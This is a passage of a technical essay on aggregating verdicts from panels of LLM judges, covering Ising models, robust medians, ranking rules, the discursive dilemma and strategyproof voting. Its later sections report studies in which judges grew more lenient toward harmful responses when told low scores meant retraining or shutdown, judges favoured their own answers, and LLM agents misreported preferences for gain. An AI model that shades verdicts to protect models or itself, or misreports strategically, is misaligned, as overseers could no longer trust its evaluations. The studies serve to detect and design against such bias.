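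Log-odds weights don't account for this, because each judge is still 80% accurate. The inverse rule makes the problem worse. The identical judges always agree with each other and agree with the third on 68% of items, so they get weights of 0.84 each and the third gets 0.68. The surprisingly popular rule happens to give the right result, because its weights of 0.16, 0.16 and 0.32 produce a tie when the third judge disagrees with the identical pair.

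### The Ising model

To handle such cases in general, a rule needs a model of how the judges' verdicts depend on one another. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, use the Ising model, which physicists developed to study magnets. For a given true answer, the probability of a pattern of verdicts is proportional to

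exp(Σ hⱼJⱼ + Σ WⱼₖJⱼJₖ).

Jⱼ is 1 if judge j accepts and 0 if it rejects, and the second sum runs over every pair of judges. The field hⱼ determines how readily judge j accepts. The coupling Wⱼₖ makes judges j and k more likely to accept together if it is positive, and less likely if it is negative. Comparing the probability of the verdicts for an acceptable answer with their probability for an unacceptable one gives

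log-odds that the answer is acceptable = constant + Σ (difference in hⱼ) × Jⱼ + Σ (difference in Wⱼₖ) × JⱼJₖ.

If the couplings are the same for both kinds of answer, their differences are zero and the last sum disappears. The best rule is still a weighted vote, but the weights now account for correlation. In the example with identical judges, each of the two gets half the usual weight, so together they count as much as the third.

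If the couplings differ, the rule has to look at pairs of verdicts. Balasubramanian and colleagues illustrate this with two judges on a panel of three who tend to agree on unacceptable answers and disagree on acceptable ones. Two judges are enough to see the effect. Suppose they behave as follows:

| | Both accept | Exactly one accepts | Both reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers | 25% | 70% | 5% |
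| Unacceptable answers | 35% | 10% | 55% |

Two judges can each be right only 60% of the time, while a rule that accepts an answer exactly when they disagree is right 80% of the time and is the best way to combine their verdicts. This can happen when acceptable and unacceptable answers are equally common. No weighted vote can follow this rule, because it would have to accept when only one judge accepts, whichever one it is, but reject when both do.

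Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that adding judges doesn't always fix the problem. In one version of their theorem, every judge is better than chance. On acceptable answers, nearly all the judges vote the same way, usually to accept but sometimes to reject. On unacceptable answers, they are more divided, and most reject. As the panel grows, a rule that accepts an answer when the vote is lopsided in either direction becomes almost certain to be right, but a rule that assumes independence still fails whenever nearly all the judges reject an acceptable answer. The theorem doesn't show that real judges behave this way, so an operator would need strong evidence before treating a near-unanimous rejection as a sign that an answer is acceptable.

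### Results with ten judges

Balasubramanian and colleagues tested the model with ten judges from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. The judges decided whether a passage answered a question, whether an online comment was toxic, and whether a news summary was correct. All the weights and couplings came from unlabelled verdicts, using a loop like that of Dawid-Skene. The table gives the accuracies in the latest version of the paper:

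| Task | Majority | Weighted vote assuming independence | Ising, same couplings | Ising, separate couplings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 80.4% | 82.0% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
| Toxicity | 69.5% | 69.4% | 78.0% | 79.2% |
| Summarization | 56.1% | 73.7% | 80.6% | 80.1% |

The Ising models beat the weighted vote by 6 to 10 points. Using separate couplings for correct and incorrect answers helped a little on relevance and toxicity, but not on summarization. This is surprising, because summarization was the task where the two sets of couplings differed most. A likely reason is that the summarization task had only 1,000 items for estimating the model. With ten judges, separate couplings require estimating 111 numbers, compared with 66 for shared couplings and 21 for the weighted vote.

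The summarization gain also looks large because majority voting did badly. It scored 56.1%, which is little better than guessing, since about half the summaries were correct. Balasubramanian and colleagues don't report how each judge did alone, so one of the ten may have beaten every rule in the table. The results also depend on the panel. Balasubramanian and colleagues used six judges in the first version of the paper, where the best Ising model scored 68% on summarization and majority voting scored 60%.

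The estimated couplings can help an operator spot redundant judges. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had the strongest coupling of any pair on all three tasks. Models from the same developer usually had stronger couplings than models from different developers, but the two DeepSeek models were an exception on summarization.

### Modelling a shared bias

Another approach is to look for the cause of the shared errors. Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, assume that judges respond both to an answer's quality and to hidden influences such as its length. For yes-or-no questions and preferences, the main version of their method works in four steps:

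1. Separate the links between particular judges from the influences that affect many judges at once.
2. Use those links to sort the judges into three groups that are roughly independent once quality and the shared influence are fixed.
3. From how the three groups' scores vary together, work out how judges typically score each combination, such as a good long answer or a bad long answer.
4. Decide which combinations represent good answers, and compute the probability that each item belongs to one of them.

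Step 4 normally assumes that quality is the strongest influence the judges share. If length influences them all more than quality does, the method may reward length instead. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a few items with human ratings when this assumption is doubtful.

The new method, tested with 11 to 20 small judges, beat majority voting by 3 to 21 points on all six datasets, which covered toxic comments and preferences between responses. Dawid-Skene was much less reliable. It beat majority voting by 10.5 points on one dataset but fell 15 points below it on two others, where judges compared responses for helpfulness and safety. Some of the new method's advantage may come from using the judges' graded scores, which majority voting reduces to yes or no. Averaging those scores beat majority voting on five of the six datasets.

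### Why Kohli found so little improvement

These gains seem to conflict with Kohli, who found that two standard methods closed at most 11% of the gap between majority voting and simulated independent voting. The studies tested different rules on different data:

| Study | Judges | Data | Rule | Change from majority, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | Three sets of language-inference questions, RewardBench | Dawid-Skene | −1.3 to +0.8 |
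| Kohli | 9 | Same | Accuracy as weight | 0 to +0.2 |
| Ai and colleagues | 4 | UltraFeedback, ARMMAN, MMLU | Estimated log-odds weights | +0.5 to +1.5 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 11 to 20 | Six toxicity and preference datasets | Dawid-Skene | −15.0 to +10.5 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 11 to 20 | Same | Shared-bias model | +3.3 to +21.4 |
| Balasubramanian and colleagues | 10 | Relevance, toxicity, summarization | Ising models | +8.5 to +24.5 |

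The results differ partly because the studies measure gains differently. Kohli's 11% is a 0.8-point gain divided by a 7.6-point gap, while the other studies report the gain over the majority vote directly. Ai and colleagues report gains about as small as Kohli's for their four strongest models.

Kohli's test of accuracy weights also had little chance of showing an improvement. On MNLI, the nine judges were right between 64% and 72% of the time, so their weights were almost equal. Because the four best judges had less total weight than the five worst, the weights could do little except break ties, and only 11 of the 1,000 items were tied. Log-odds weights would have changed almost nothing either. The result is weak evidence about panels whose members differ greatly in accuracy.

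The evidence on Dawid-Skene is more consistent. Kohli found that it sometimes beats the majority vote and sometimes does worse, and so did Zhao and colleagues. This is expected, because the method can rate judges as accurate when they make the same errors.

Kohli did not test the Ising model or the shared-bias model. In the closest test, Kohli used gold items to choose weights that allow for correlations between judges' errors. This raised accuracy on RewardBench from 92.7% to 94.1%, closing about a fifth of the gap, but lowered it on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%. Kohli argues that when the judges provide only about two independent votes' worth of information, no weighting scheme can produce a third. That is a reasonable warning about weighted votes, but it doesn't rule out larger gains from rules that use pairs of verdicts. In the two-judge example above, such a rule does better than any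 weighted vote.

On three of Kohli's four datasets, the best single judge beat every combining rule tested, including those that used gold items. Neither Balasubramanian and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues make this comparison, so their gains show that a panel can do much better than its own majority vote, but not that it is worth using instead of its best judge.

For a panel of five, the sensible default is a majority vote or a threshold based on how bad each kind of error is. Log-odds weights are worth using when gold items show that some judges are much more accurate than others. Rules that learn from unlabelled verdicts need far more items, often a thousand or more for an Ising model. Before relying on such a rule, an operator should test it on separate gold items to confirm that it beats both the majority vote and the best single judge.

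## Combining scores, rankings and linked criteria

A score out of five tells the operator more than a yes or no, but it also lets a single faulty judge do more damage. Suppose five judges score an answer from 0 to 5. Four of them give 4, 4, 5 and 4. The fifth returns its verdict in a format that the operator's software can't read, and the software records a 0. Four common rules give these results:

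| Rule | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Add the scores and divide by five | 3.4 |
| Trimmed mean | Drop the highest and lowest scores, then average the rest | 4 |
| Median | Take the middle score | 4 |
| Geometric median | Take the point with the smallest total distance to the scores | 4 |

The geometric median can differ from the ordinary median only when each judge scores several criteria.

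Asking the judge again or leaving its score out handles this failure better than any of these rules, and the operator can do either because software can detect a verdict that it can't read. If the score is left out, the mean of the other four is 4.25. Recording a 0 is especially risky when 0 is a good score. In *No-Harm-Jury*, Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa (2026) had five judges score medical answers for harm, from 0 for none to 1 for the most severe. On such a scale, a failure recorded as 0 would count as a verdict that the answer is harmless. Medians and trimmed means are more useful against failures that look like ordinary scores, such as a judge that gives every answer a 5.

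### How many bad scores a rule can survive

A rule's breakdown point is the smallest share of the scores that someone would have to replace to move the result as far as they liked. With five judges, the breakdown point is one in five for the mean, two in five for a trimmed mean that drops one score from each end, and three in five for the median. No reasonable rule can do much better than the median, because once most of the scores are bad, you can't tell from the scores alone which ones to believe.

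Taking the median gives small panels little protection against bad scores. With three judges, two bad scores can determine the median, so scores of 4, 0 and 0 give a median of 0. With two judges, the median is the same as the mean, so one bad score affects the result. This matters for panels whose judges step aside for models from their own developer. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a test of legal consultation, used the median score of three judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but the mean of the remaining two when one stepped aside. Models from those three developers therefore had no protection against one bad score, unlike other models.

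### The geometric median

Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *RoPoLL*, propose the geometric median for panels that score several criteria. It treats each judge's scores as a point in space, with one dimension per criterion, and finds the central point as follows:

1. Start at the mean of the judges' points.
2. Measure the distance from the current position to each judge's point.
3. Take a weighted average of the points, giving each judge a weight of 1 divided by its distance.
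4. Move to that average and repeat from step 2 until the position settles.

Suppose the five judges score accuracy and safety, and their scores are (4, 5), (4, 4), (5, 4), (4, 4) and (0, 0). The last judge failed. The mean is (3.4, 3.4). The failed judge's scores are far from the mean, so the first round gives them only 6% of the total weight and moves the position to (3.93, 3.93). Further rounds bring it to (4, 4).

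Taking the median of each criterion separately also gives (4, 4) here, but it can produce a combination of scores that represents none of the judges. Suppose three judges score accuracy, safety and completeness as (5, 1, 1), (1, 5, 1) and (1, 1, 5). The separate medians are (1, 1, 1), which total 3, although each judge's scores total 7. The geometric median is (2.33, 2.33, 2.33), which keeps the total at 7.

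### Is the mean's bias really unbounded?

The argument for the geometric median rests on a standard model of faulty data called Huber contamination. Judge i usually gives a noisy but unbiased score. With probability αᵢ, it gives a faulty score instead, and the model places no limits on what that score may be. The expected error of the mean is then

(1/n) × Σ αᵢ(mᵢ − t),

where t is the correct score and mᵢ is the average of judge i's faulty scores. Acharya and colleagues conclude that the mean has "unbounded bias", however many judges there are, because one judge's faulty scores could be arbitrarily far from the truth.

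That conclusion doesn't hold on a scale with fixed limits. If scores run from 0 to K, no faulty score can be more than K away from the correct one, so the bias can't exceed K times the average failure rate. Judges' scores do have fixed limits, as is acknowledged in an appendix to the paper.

This bound is small at the natural failure rates in the paper. Acharya and colleagues ran 13 open-weight judges, with 4 billion to 675 billion parameters, on three sets of scored answers. Unreadable verdicts, which their software recorded as zeros, made up 0.6% of verdicts on HelpSteer 2, 3.4% on HelpSteer 3 and almost none on UltraFeedback. HelpSteer 2 uses a scale from 0 to 4, so failures at that rate could bias the mean by at most 0.024 points. On a single answer, however, one faulty judge out of three can move the mean by up to 1.33 points, so using a median matters more for decisions about individual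 answers than for averages over a large batch.

### Results with artificial failures

Acharya and colleagues also replaced up to half of the scores with artificial failures and compared the mean with the geometric median on panels of three judges. They measured root mean squared error, a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large misses. They used 1,000 answers each from HelpSteer 2 and UltraFeedback and 100 from HelpSteer 3, although a longer version of *RoPoLL* gives the HelpSteer 3 count as 2,017.

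The most dramatic result came from faulty scores far outside the scale. With 40% of scores corrupted on HelpSteer 2, the error was about 4,951 for the mean and 9.2 for the geometric median. Even 9.2 is more than twice the largest error possible on a scale from 0 to 4. Rejecting scores outside the scale would have prevented both errors.

In a more realistic test, the researchers corrupted scores by setting each criterion at random to the top or bottom of the scale. When they corrupted 30% of HelpSteer 2 scores this way, one panel's error was 1.45 with the mean and 1.18 with the geometric median. The panel also beat Mistral-Large-3, a single judge with 18 times as many parameters, whose error was 1.55. That comparison favours the panel, because the researchers corrupted the single judge's scores at the same rate and there were no other judges' scores to offset the corrupted ones.

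When the artificial failures were scored as zeros, as naturally occurring unreadable verdicts are, the median and the mean differed by no more than 0.3 points. The median is not always more accurate. Suppose three judges would each correctly score an answer 4, but each score has a 30% chance of becoming 0. If one score is lost, the median is still 4 and the mean falls to 2.67. If two are lost, the median falls to 0 and the mean to 1.33. The root mean squared error is 1.86 for the median and 1.60 for the mean. In this example, the median does better only when fewer than one score in six is lost, which is true of most judges in practice.

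When nothing had gone wrong, using the geometric median raised the error only slightly, typically by 0.9% and at most by 6.4%. Separate medians for each criterion performed about as well as the geometric median except in the test with random extremes, so an operator who already uses them has little reason to switch. When the added errors were random noise centred on the correct score, the mean performed slightly better than either.

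### Errors that every judge shares

None of these rules removes a bias that most of the judges share. The contamination model excludes this problem by assuming that judges are unbiased whenever they aren't faulty. Yet in the same study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 scored the truthfulness of UltraFeedback answers 0.70, 0.76 and 0.80 points below the reference scores on average. A panel of these three would be about 0.75 points too strict with the mean, and a median would not correct it. (The reference scores came from GPT-4, so GPT-4 may have been the lenient one.)

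*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLM judges with decision models, which are cheaper and faster, and measured how often errors remain after taking the median. One decision model made 84 confident errors, and the median of three LLM judges gave the same wrong answer on 73 of them. The median never beat the most accurate judge in the comparison and trailed it by up to 12.8 points, although that judge was chosen using the same items.

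### Combining probabilities instead of scores

Two judges can both give a 4 even though one puts nearly all its probability on 4 and the other spreads its probability over 3, 4 and 5. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) combines the judges' probabilities before turning them into a score. For each item, a small trained model gives each judge a weight, and the method multiplies the judges' weighted probabilities for each possible score. The final score is the average of the possible scores, weighted by the combined probabilities.

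The gains over a single judge were modest. Across 16 combinations of dataset and scoring scale, the method's rank correlation with human scores was on average 0.039 higher than the best of its six small judges achieved, and it was higher in 12 of the 16. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.78, so no way of combining their scores could correct much.

Multiplying probabilities also lets a single judge nearly rule out the correct score by giving it a probability near zero, even when the other judges support it. Adding COMET, a specialised measure of translation quality, to a panel of three judges lowered the correlation from 0.247 to 0.162, although COMET alone reached 0.433. When a judge's probabilities are available, most operators may only need to use them to calculate its average score, which usually agrees with people better than its single most likely score.

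### Turning rankings into one ranking

When an operator wants to compare several answers, each judge can rank them from best to worst. Three well-known rules combine the rankings:

- Borda gives an answer one point for every answer that a judge ranks below it, and adds up the points from all the judges.
- Copeland compares the answers two at a time by majority vote and ranks them by how many of these contests they win.
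- Kemeny considers every possible order of the answers. For each order, it counts how often a judge disagrees about which of two answers is better, and it chooses the order with the fewest disagreements.

Suppose three judges rank answers X, Y and Z like this:

| Judge | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | X | Y | Z |
| B | Y | Z | X |
| C | Z | X | Y |

Majority preferences can form a cycle even when each judge's ranking is consistent. If three judges rank the answers X–Y–Z, Y–Z–X and Z–X–Y, two of them prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. Condorcet, who proved the jury theorem, also discovered these cycles. Under Borda every answer gets three points, under Copeland every answer wins one contest, and under Kemeny the judges' three orders tie with four disagreements each. The rankings are symmetrical, so any rule that treats all judges alike and all answers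 alike must produce a tie.

The rules can disagree when the rankings are less symmetrical. Suppose three judges rank the answers X, Y, Z and two rank them Y, Z, X. Borda gives Y seven points and X six, so Y wins. X wins under Copeland because it beats both other answers by three votes to two. Kemeny also puts X first, since the order X, Y, Z has four pairwise disagreements with the judges' rankings and the best order starting with Y has five.

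Borda's result also depends on an answer that nobody thinks is best. All five judges prefer Y to Z, but if Z drops out, X beats Y by three points to two. When an operator wants to know which of two models is better, adding a third shouldn't change the result. Copeland and Kemeny can also have this problem when there are cycles. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for ranking three or more options can avoid it completely if the rule must always produce a consistent ranking, follow unanimous preferences and not copy one judge.

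Kemeny handles cycles better than Copeland when some majorities are larger than others. With three answers in a cycle, Kemeny overrules the smallest majority, while Copeland declares a tie. Kemeny's drawback is the amount of calculation it needs. Six answers have 720 possible orders, which a computer can check instantly, but ten have more than 3.6 million.

### Models that rank one another's answers

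Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Judge Themselves*, tested these rules on six models, three versions of GPT-4o and three Claude models from 2024. Every model answered each question and then ranked all six answers, including its own, without being told who wrote them. The researchers compared the combined rankings with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes between pairs of answers. On a set of general questions written by GPT-4, the average correlations were:

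| Source of the ranking | Pearson correlation | Kendall correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 0.313 | 0.291 |
| Borda | 0.302 | 0.348 |
| Copeland | 0.342 | 0.322 |
| Kemeny | 0.367 | 0.362 |

Gao and colleagues recommend the Kemeny method, but the evidence for preferring it is weak. Correlations varied greatly from question to question (the standard deviation of Kemeny's Pearson correlation was about 0.54), and whether Borda or Copeland does better depends on the measure.

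The comparison with people is also flawed because Chatbot Arena ranks models overall, not their answers to a particular question. If a usually weaker model wrote the best answer and the judges correctly put it first, their correlation with the leaderboard would fall. The study is better evidence about ranking models over a whole dataset. On school mathematics, averaging the Kemeny rankings gave a correlation with the leaderboard of 0.94, compared with 0.32 for ranking the models by accuracy. But with only six models, a few changes of position can alter a correlation considerably.

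Combining rankings reduced the effect of models favouring themselves, but not always by much. Claude 3.5 Haiku placed itself 0.90 positions higher on average than the other models placed it. Removing every model's ranking of itself changed Haiku's combined position by only 0.04, but moved the newest GPT-4o down by 0.31, so excluding self-rankings is still worthwhile.

Judges may not need to rank every answer. When each judge ranked only three of the six answers, the combined rankings agreed with the leaderboard about as well as when each ranked all six. This could save a lot of work when there are many models to compare.

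### When the criteria pass and the answer fails

Many scoring guides link several criteria to a final verdict. Suppose an answer about warfarin cites a study, and the guide passes it only if the study exists and the quoted passage supports the answer's claim. Three judges reach these verdicts:

| Judge | The study exists | The passage supports the claim | The answer passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
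| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge has applied the guide correctly to its own conclusions. But a majority accepts each criterion and a majority rejects the answer, which contradicts the guide. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma.

Choosing a different voting threshold doesn't solve the problem in general. In 2002 Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that no procedure can satisfy all of these conditions:

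- It works for every possible combination of verdicts, provided each judge's own verdicts are complete and consistent.
- It treats all judges equally.
- The panel's verdict on each statement depends only on the judges' verdicts on that statement, and in the same way for every statement.
- The panel's verdicts are complete and consistent. It accepts either a statement or its negation, never both, and it accepts whatever follows logically from the statements it accepts.

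The theorem applies when two or more judges evaluate a set of statements that includes at least two independent criteria, the conclusion that both hold, and the negations of all three.

The table is enough to prove the theorem for three judges. Because the procedure treats all judges alike and all statements alike, whether the panel accepts a statement can depend only on how many judges accept it. Suppose two judges are enough. The panel then accepts both criteria, so it must pass the answer. But two judges also accept the statement "the answer does not pass", so the panel must accept that too, which is a contradiction.

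Now suppose two acceptances are not enough. The panel doesn't accept that the study exists, so it must accept that the study doesn't exist, which only one judge accepts. One acceptance must therefore be enough. The panel then passes the answer because Judge A accepts it. Passing the answer implies that the study exists, which is again a contradiction.

### Voting on the criteria or on the conclusion

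An operator has to give up at least one of List and Pettit's conditions, and usually chooses between two procedures. The panel can vote on each criterion and apply the guide to the results to get the final verdict, which means ignoring the judges' votes on the conclusion. Or it can vote only on the conclusion, which leaves it without a collective view of the criteria. In the example, the answer passes under the first procedure and fails under the second.

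The two procedures make different kinds of mistakes. Suppose five judges are each right 80% of the time on each criterion, and all their errors are independent. The panel then reaches the correct final verdict this often:

| The answer | Correct verdict | Vote on the criteria | Vote on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets both criteria | Pass | 88.8% | 74.9% |
| Meets one criterion | Fail | 94.5% | 96.8% |
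| Meets neither | Fail | 99.7% | 99.9% |

Voting on the conclusion is stricter because each judge must get both criteria right to pass a good answer, which happens 64% of the time. The difference grows with the number of criteria. With five, the panel passes a good answer 74% of the time by voting on the criteria but only 20% of the time by voting on the conclusion. Long scoring guides therefore usually need a vote on each criterion. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) takes a majority vote of three judges on every assertion it checks. Voting this way also shows the operator which criterion an answer failed.

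These calculations assume that judges are good at every criterion. If most judges miss a particular problem, the answer will pass the vote on that criterion. It may still fail a vote on the conclusion, because some judges may object to it for other reasons.

The harm scores in *No-Harm-Jury* show how much the two procedures can differ. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa took the median of five judges' scores on each of seven kinds of harm, such as false information or loss of privacy, and flagged an answer if any median reached 0.4. The median of five scores reaches 0.4 only when at least three judges give 0.4 or more, so this is a majority vote on each criterion. If all five judges saw serious harm but each saw a different kind, every median could stay below 0.4, and the answer would then not be flagged.

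When missing a harmful answer would have serious consequences, the operator can require an answer to pass both votes. This catches answers that the judges agree are bad even if they disagree about why, but it also rejects more good answers. If the judges have a stake in the outcome, the choice of procedure also affects whether they gain by misreporting.

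## Voting rules that leave nothing to gain from misreporting

A judge may reach the right conclusion but report the wrong one. A well-chosen voting rule can remove the reward for misreporting, but it makes no difference if the judge misreports out of a habit left by training rather than in response to a reward.

### Verdicts that change with the stakes

Gupta and colleagues tested whether judges change their verdicts when told what will happen to the model being assessed. They collected 1,520 responses, ranging from clearly safe to openly harmful. Three open-weight judges labelled every response safe or unsafe under four prompts, giving 18,240 judgements. One prompt mentioned no consequences. The other three added, respectively, that low scores would lead to retraining, that low scores would lead to permanent shutdown, and that high scores would lead to deployment to millions of users.

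The judges mostly became more lenient, especially on subtly harmful responses. The table gives the share of these responses that each judge labelled unsafe on HarmBench, a safety benchmark:

| Judge | No consequences | Retraining | Shutdown | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 33.1% | 26.0% | 30.8% | 23.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 31.3% |

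The effect was smaller across all kinds of response on HarmBench and a second safety benchmark, WildGuard. The detailed results imply average drops of 0.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the judge and the prompt, although the main text gives 2.2 to 3.5. Of 72 comparisons with the neutral prompt, 46 showed a shift towards leniency, 16 showed a shift towards strictness and 10 showed no change.

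Gupta and colleagues expected the deployment prompt to make judges stricter, but it made them more lenient too. This suggests that judges are generally more lenient when something is at stake, rather than calculating the consequences. None of the prompts made a low score good for the model, so the study can't show whether judges would become stricter if that helped the model. The study also didn't test an added sentence of similar length that mentioned no consequences, so some of the effect may come from the extra text.

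A keyword search of DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning found no mention of the consequences in 4,560 judgements. This is surprising because the search terms included "consequence" and "permanently", which a judge discussing harmful content should sometimes use, so the search may not have worked properly. Even if it did, the result doesn't show whether the judge changed its conclusion or only its report.

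### Judges that favour their own answers

There is more evidence about judges that assess their own work. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers without knowing who wrote them. To separate favouritism from quality, the researchers compared different judges' rankings of the same answer:

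rank bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model that wrote it.

All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models did, by 1.22 places on average. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen3.8-27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It was about the same when the judges had no scoring criteria, and showing them the authors' names reduced it by only 0.09 places. The judges were probably responding to something in the answers themselves, such as style.

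Excluding each model's ranking of its own answer reverses the order of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5. Over all eight judges, Sol is slightly ahead, with an average rank of 4.30 to Sonnet's 4.39. Without the self-rankings, Sonnet is ahead, with an average of 4.47 to Sol's 4.67.

A judge that prefers its own answer may be right. If only one model has learned that taking paracetamol regularly strengthens warfarin's effect, it will include the warning and rightly rank its own answer higher than the other models do. Ansari and colleagues have not finished their physician review, so their results don't show which judges were right.

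Judges also favour models related to them. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four families of open-weight models, with no judge assessing its own answers. Each family's answers got more support from that family's judge than from the other judges, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for other families mostly reflects the quality of the answers, so that measure made the strongest family, Qwen, look heavily biased and the weakest, Yi, look unbiased.

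Familiar wording may explain much of this effect. On average, each word or word fragment was about twice as predictable to a judge in answers from its own family as in other answers. Adjusting for predictability reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. The order of the answers had a larger effect. Reversing two answers changed the winner in 55.4% of comparisons.

Other studies disagree about how common favouritism is. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro score about 450 conversations from 1 to 5. Claude gave Claude models 0.34 points more than other models, but GPT-5.2 and Gemini also scored Claude models higher, by 0.39 and 0.35 points. After adjusting for how each judge used the scale, they found a bias of only 0.01 points. Buckley and colleagues also found no systematic favouritism on clinical tasks. By contrast, *CAREBench*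 (2026), a test of child safety, found that judges were modestly more lenient towards their own families. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured themselves, two earlier Claude models hardly did, and Llama 3 8B marked itself down.

Part of the disagreement may come from using scores instead of rankings. In the study by Ansari and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 scored its own answers 0.02 points higher than the other judges did, on a five-point scale, but ranked them almost one place higher. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the others did but ranked them 2.22 places higher. Operators should therefore check for favouritism in the format the panel will use.

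### When models respond to incentives

Language models can also misreport because it benefits them. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, used GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash as agents in simulated matching markets. In one market, five job seekers each submitted a ranking of five companies, and a fixed procedure assigned them to jobs. The prompt told every agent its own true preferences, everyone else's preferences and how the procedure worked.

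Under the Boston mechanism, a company chooses first among the job seekers who ranked it first, and its choice is final. A job seeker who is unlikely to get its favourite company may therefore do better by ranking a safer choice first. The agents often misreported in this way, and many of them got better matches as a result.

The agents were much more truthful when misreporting couldn't help them. Under deferred acceptance, a company can drop a job seeker it has provisionally accepted if a better one applies later, so job seekers lose nothing by applying to their favourites first. With two sets of preferences from an earlier experiment with people, 95% of the agents reported truthfully, compared with about 55% of the people. When agents took turns choosing in a random order, 99% to 100% were truthful.

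Agents don't always report honestly, even when a rule guarantees that misreporting can't help them. Top trading cycles, a more complicated procedure based on exchanging priorities, has the same guarantee, but Gemini's truthfulness was mostly between 70% and 90%. Agents may need to understand a rule before they respond to it correctly. Some agents also named the procedure or its best strategy without a hint from the prompt, so they may have been recalling economics textbooks.

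These agents had a goal because their prompts gave them one. An ordinary judge may have no goal beyond answering its prompt, in which case its distorted verdicts are a bias. A better voting rule won't remove a bias, but excluding the judge from certain comparisons, correcting its scores or hiding the consequences from it might. A judge is more likely to respond to incentives if training has rewarded it for getting particular outcomes, or if its prompt tells it to represent someone. An operator can test for this by giving a judge the same items under different voting rules and explaining each rule in the prompt. The distortion should change with the rule if the judge is responding to incentives, but not if it is biased.

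### Majority voting on two options

A voting rule is strategyproof if no judge can get an outcome it prefers by misreporting, whatever the other judges do.

Under majority voting between two options, a judge gains nothing by misreporting. Suppose judge C, on a panel of five, prefers that the panel reject an answer. If the other four split 4–0 or 3–1, C's vote doesn't affect the result. If they split 2–2, C's vote decides the result, and C gets the outcome it prefers only by voting to reject.

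The same argument works for any fixed threshold and for weights that the operator sets in advance. It can fail when the operator bases the weights on how often judges agree, because C may then gain influence over later items by voting with the majority on this one. Majority voting also gives C no reason to read the answer carefully, and encouraging careful reading is one purpose of rewarding reports.

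### Why the median resists exaggeration

Scores give judges more room to exaggerate. Suppose three judges' honest scores for an answer are 3, 4 and 8 out of 10, and each judge's goal is to bring the panel's score as close as possible to its own. If they all report honestly, the mean is 5. The judge at 8 can raise it to 5.67 by reporting 10. The judge at 4 can instead lower it to 4 by reporting 1.

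If all three exaggerate, they reach an equilibrium with reported scores of 0, 2 and 10. The mean is then 4, which suits the middle judge. The other two would gain by exaggerating further but have reached the ends of the scale. The panel's score is reasonable, but each judge's reported score is two or three points away from its honest score, so an operator who uses the reported scores to check the judges will be misled.

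The median of the honest scores is 4, and no judge can gain by misreporting. The judge at 8 can report 10 without affecting the result, and reporting less than 4 would move the median further from 8. Similarly, the judge at 3 can only move the median up, away from 3. The judge at 4 cannot gain because the median already equals its honest score.

A trimmed mean doesn't have this protection on larger panels. Suppose five judges believe an answer deserves 3, 4, 5, 6 and 8. Dropping the highest and lowest scores leaves a mean of 5. If the judge who favors 6 reports 10 instead, the remaining scores are 4, 5 and 8, and the mean rises to 5.67, closer to the 6 that judge wanted.

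The median is strategyproof if the judges' preferences are single-peaked, a condition the economist Hervé Moulin used in a 1980 theorem. This means that each judge has one favourite score and ranks other scores lower the further they are from it in either direction. Suppose the operator sends every answer that scores 3 or less to a physician. The judge at 8 might then prefer a final score of 3 to a 4, because a 3 leads to a physician's review. Its preferences would not be single-peaked, and it could get the review by reporting 3 instead of 8, which lowers the median to 3.

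Moulin also showed that the median stays strategyproof when an operator adds fixed scores before taking it. Adding two zeros to judges' scores of 3, 4 and 8, for example, gives a median of 3, the lowest of the judges' scores. A cautious operator can therefore use the lowest or second-lowest score, and judges still gain nothing by misreporting.

*The Limits of Tolerance* (Miller, 2026) extends the theory to judges who report a range, such as how far left or right a chatbot's answer may acceptably lean. The operator can take the median of the lower limits and, separately, the median of the upper limits. If three judges report ranges of 1 to 6, 2 to 3 and 4 to 5, the result is 2 to 5. This method is strategyproof under a version of the single-peaked condition for ranges. Miller proves that averaging the limits with equal weight for each judge is not strategyproof.

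### Three or more options

When judges choose among three or more answers, there may be no way to order them so that everyone's preferences are single-peaked. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, proved in the 1970s, covers rules that always pick one winner and let judges rank the answers in any order. If at least three answers can win, the only strategyproof rule is to choose one judge in advance and always follow its first choice.

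Under the Borda count, a judge can change the winner by misreporting its ranking. Judges A and B rank four answers X, Y, Z, W, and judge C ranks them Y, X, Z, W. X beats Y by 8 points to 7. If C moves X to the bottom of its ranking, Y beats X by 7 to 6.

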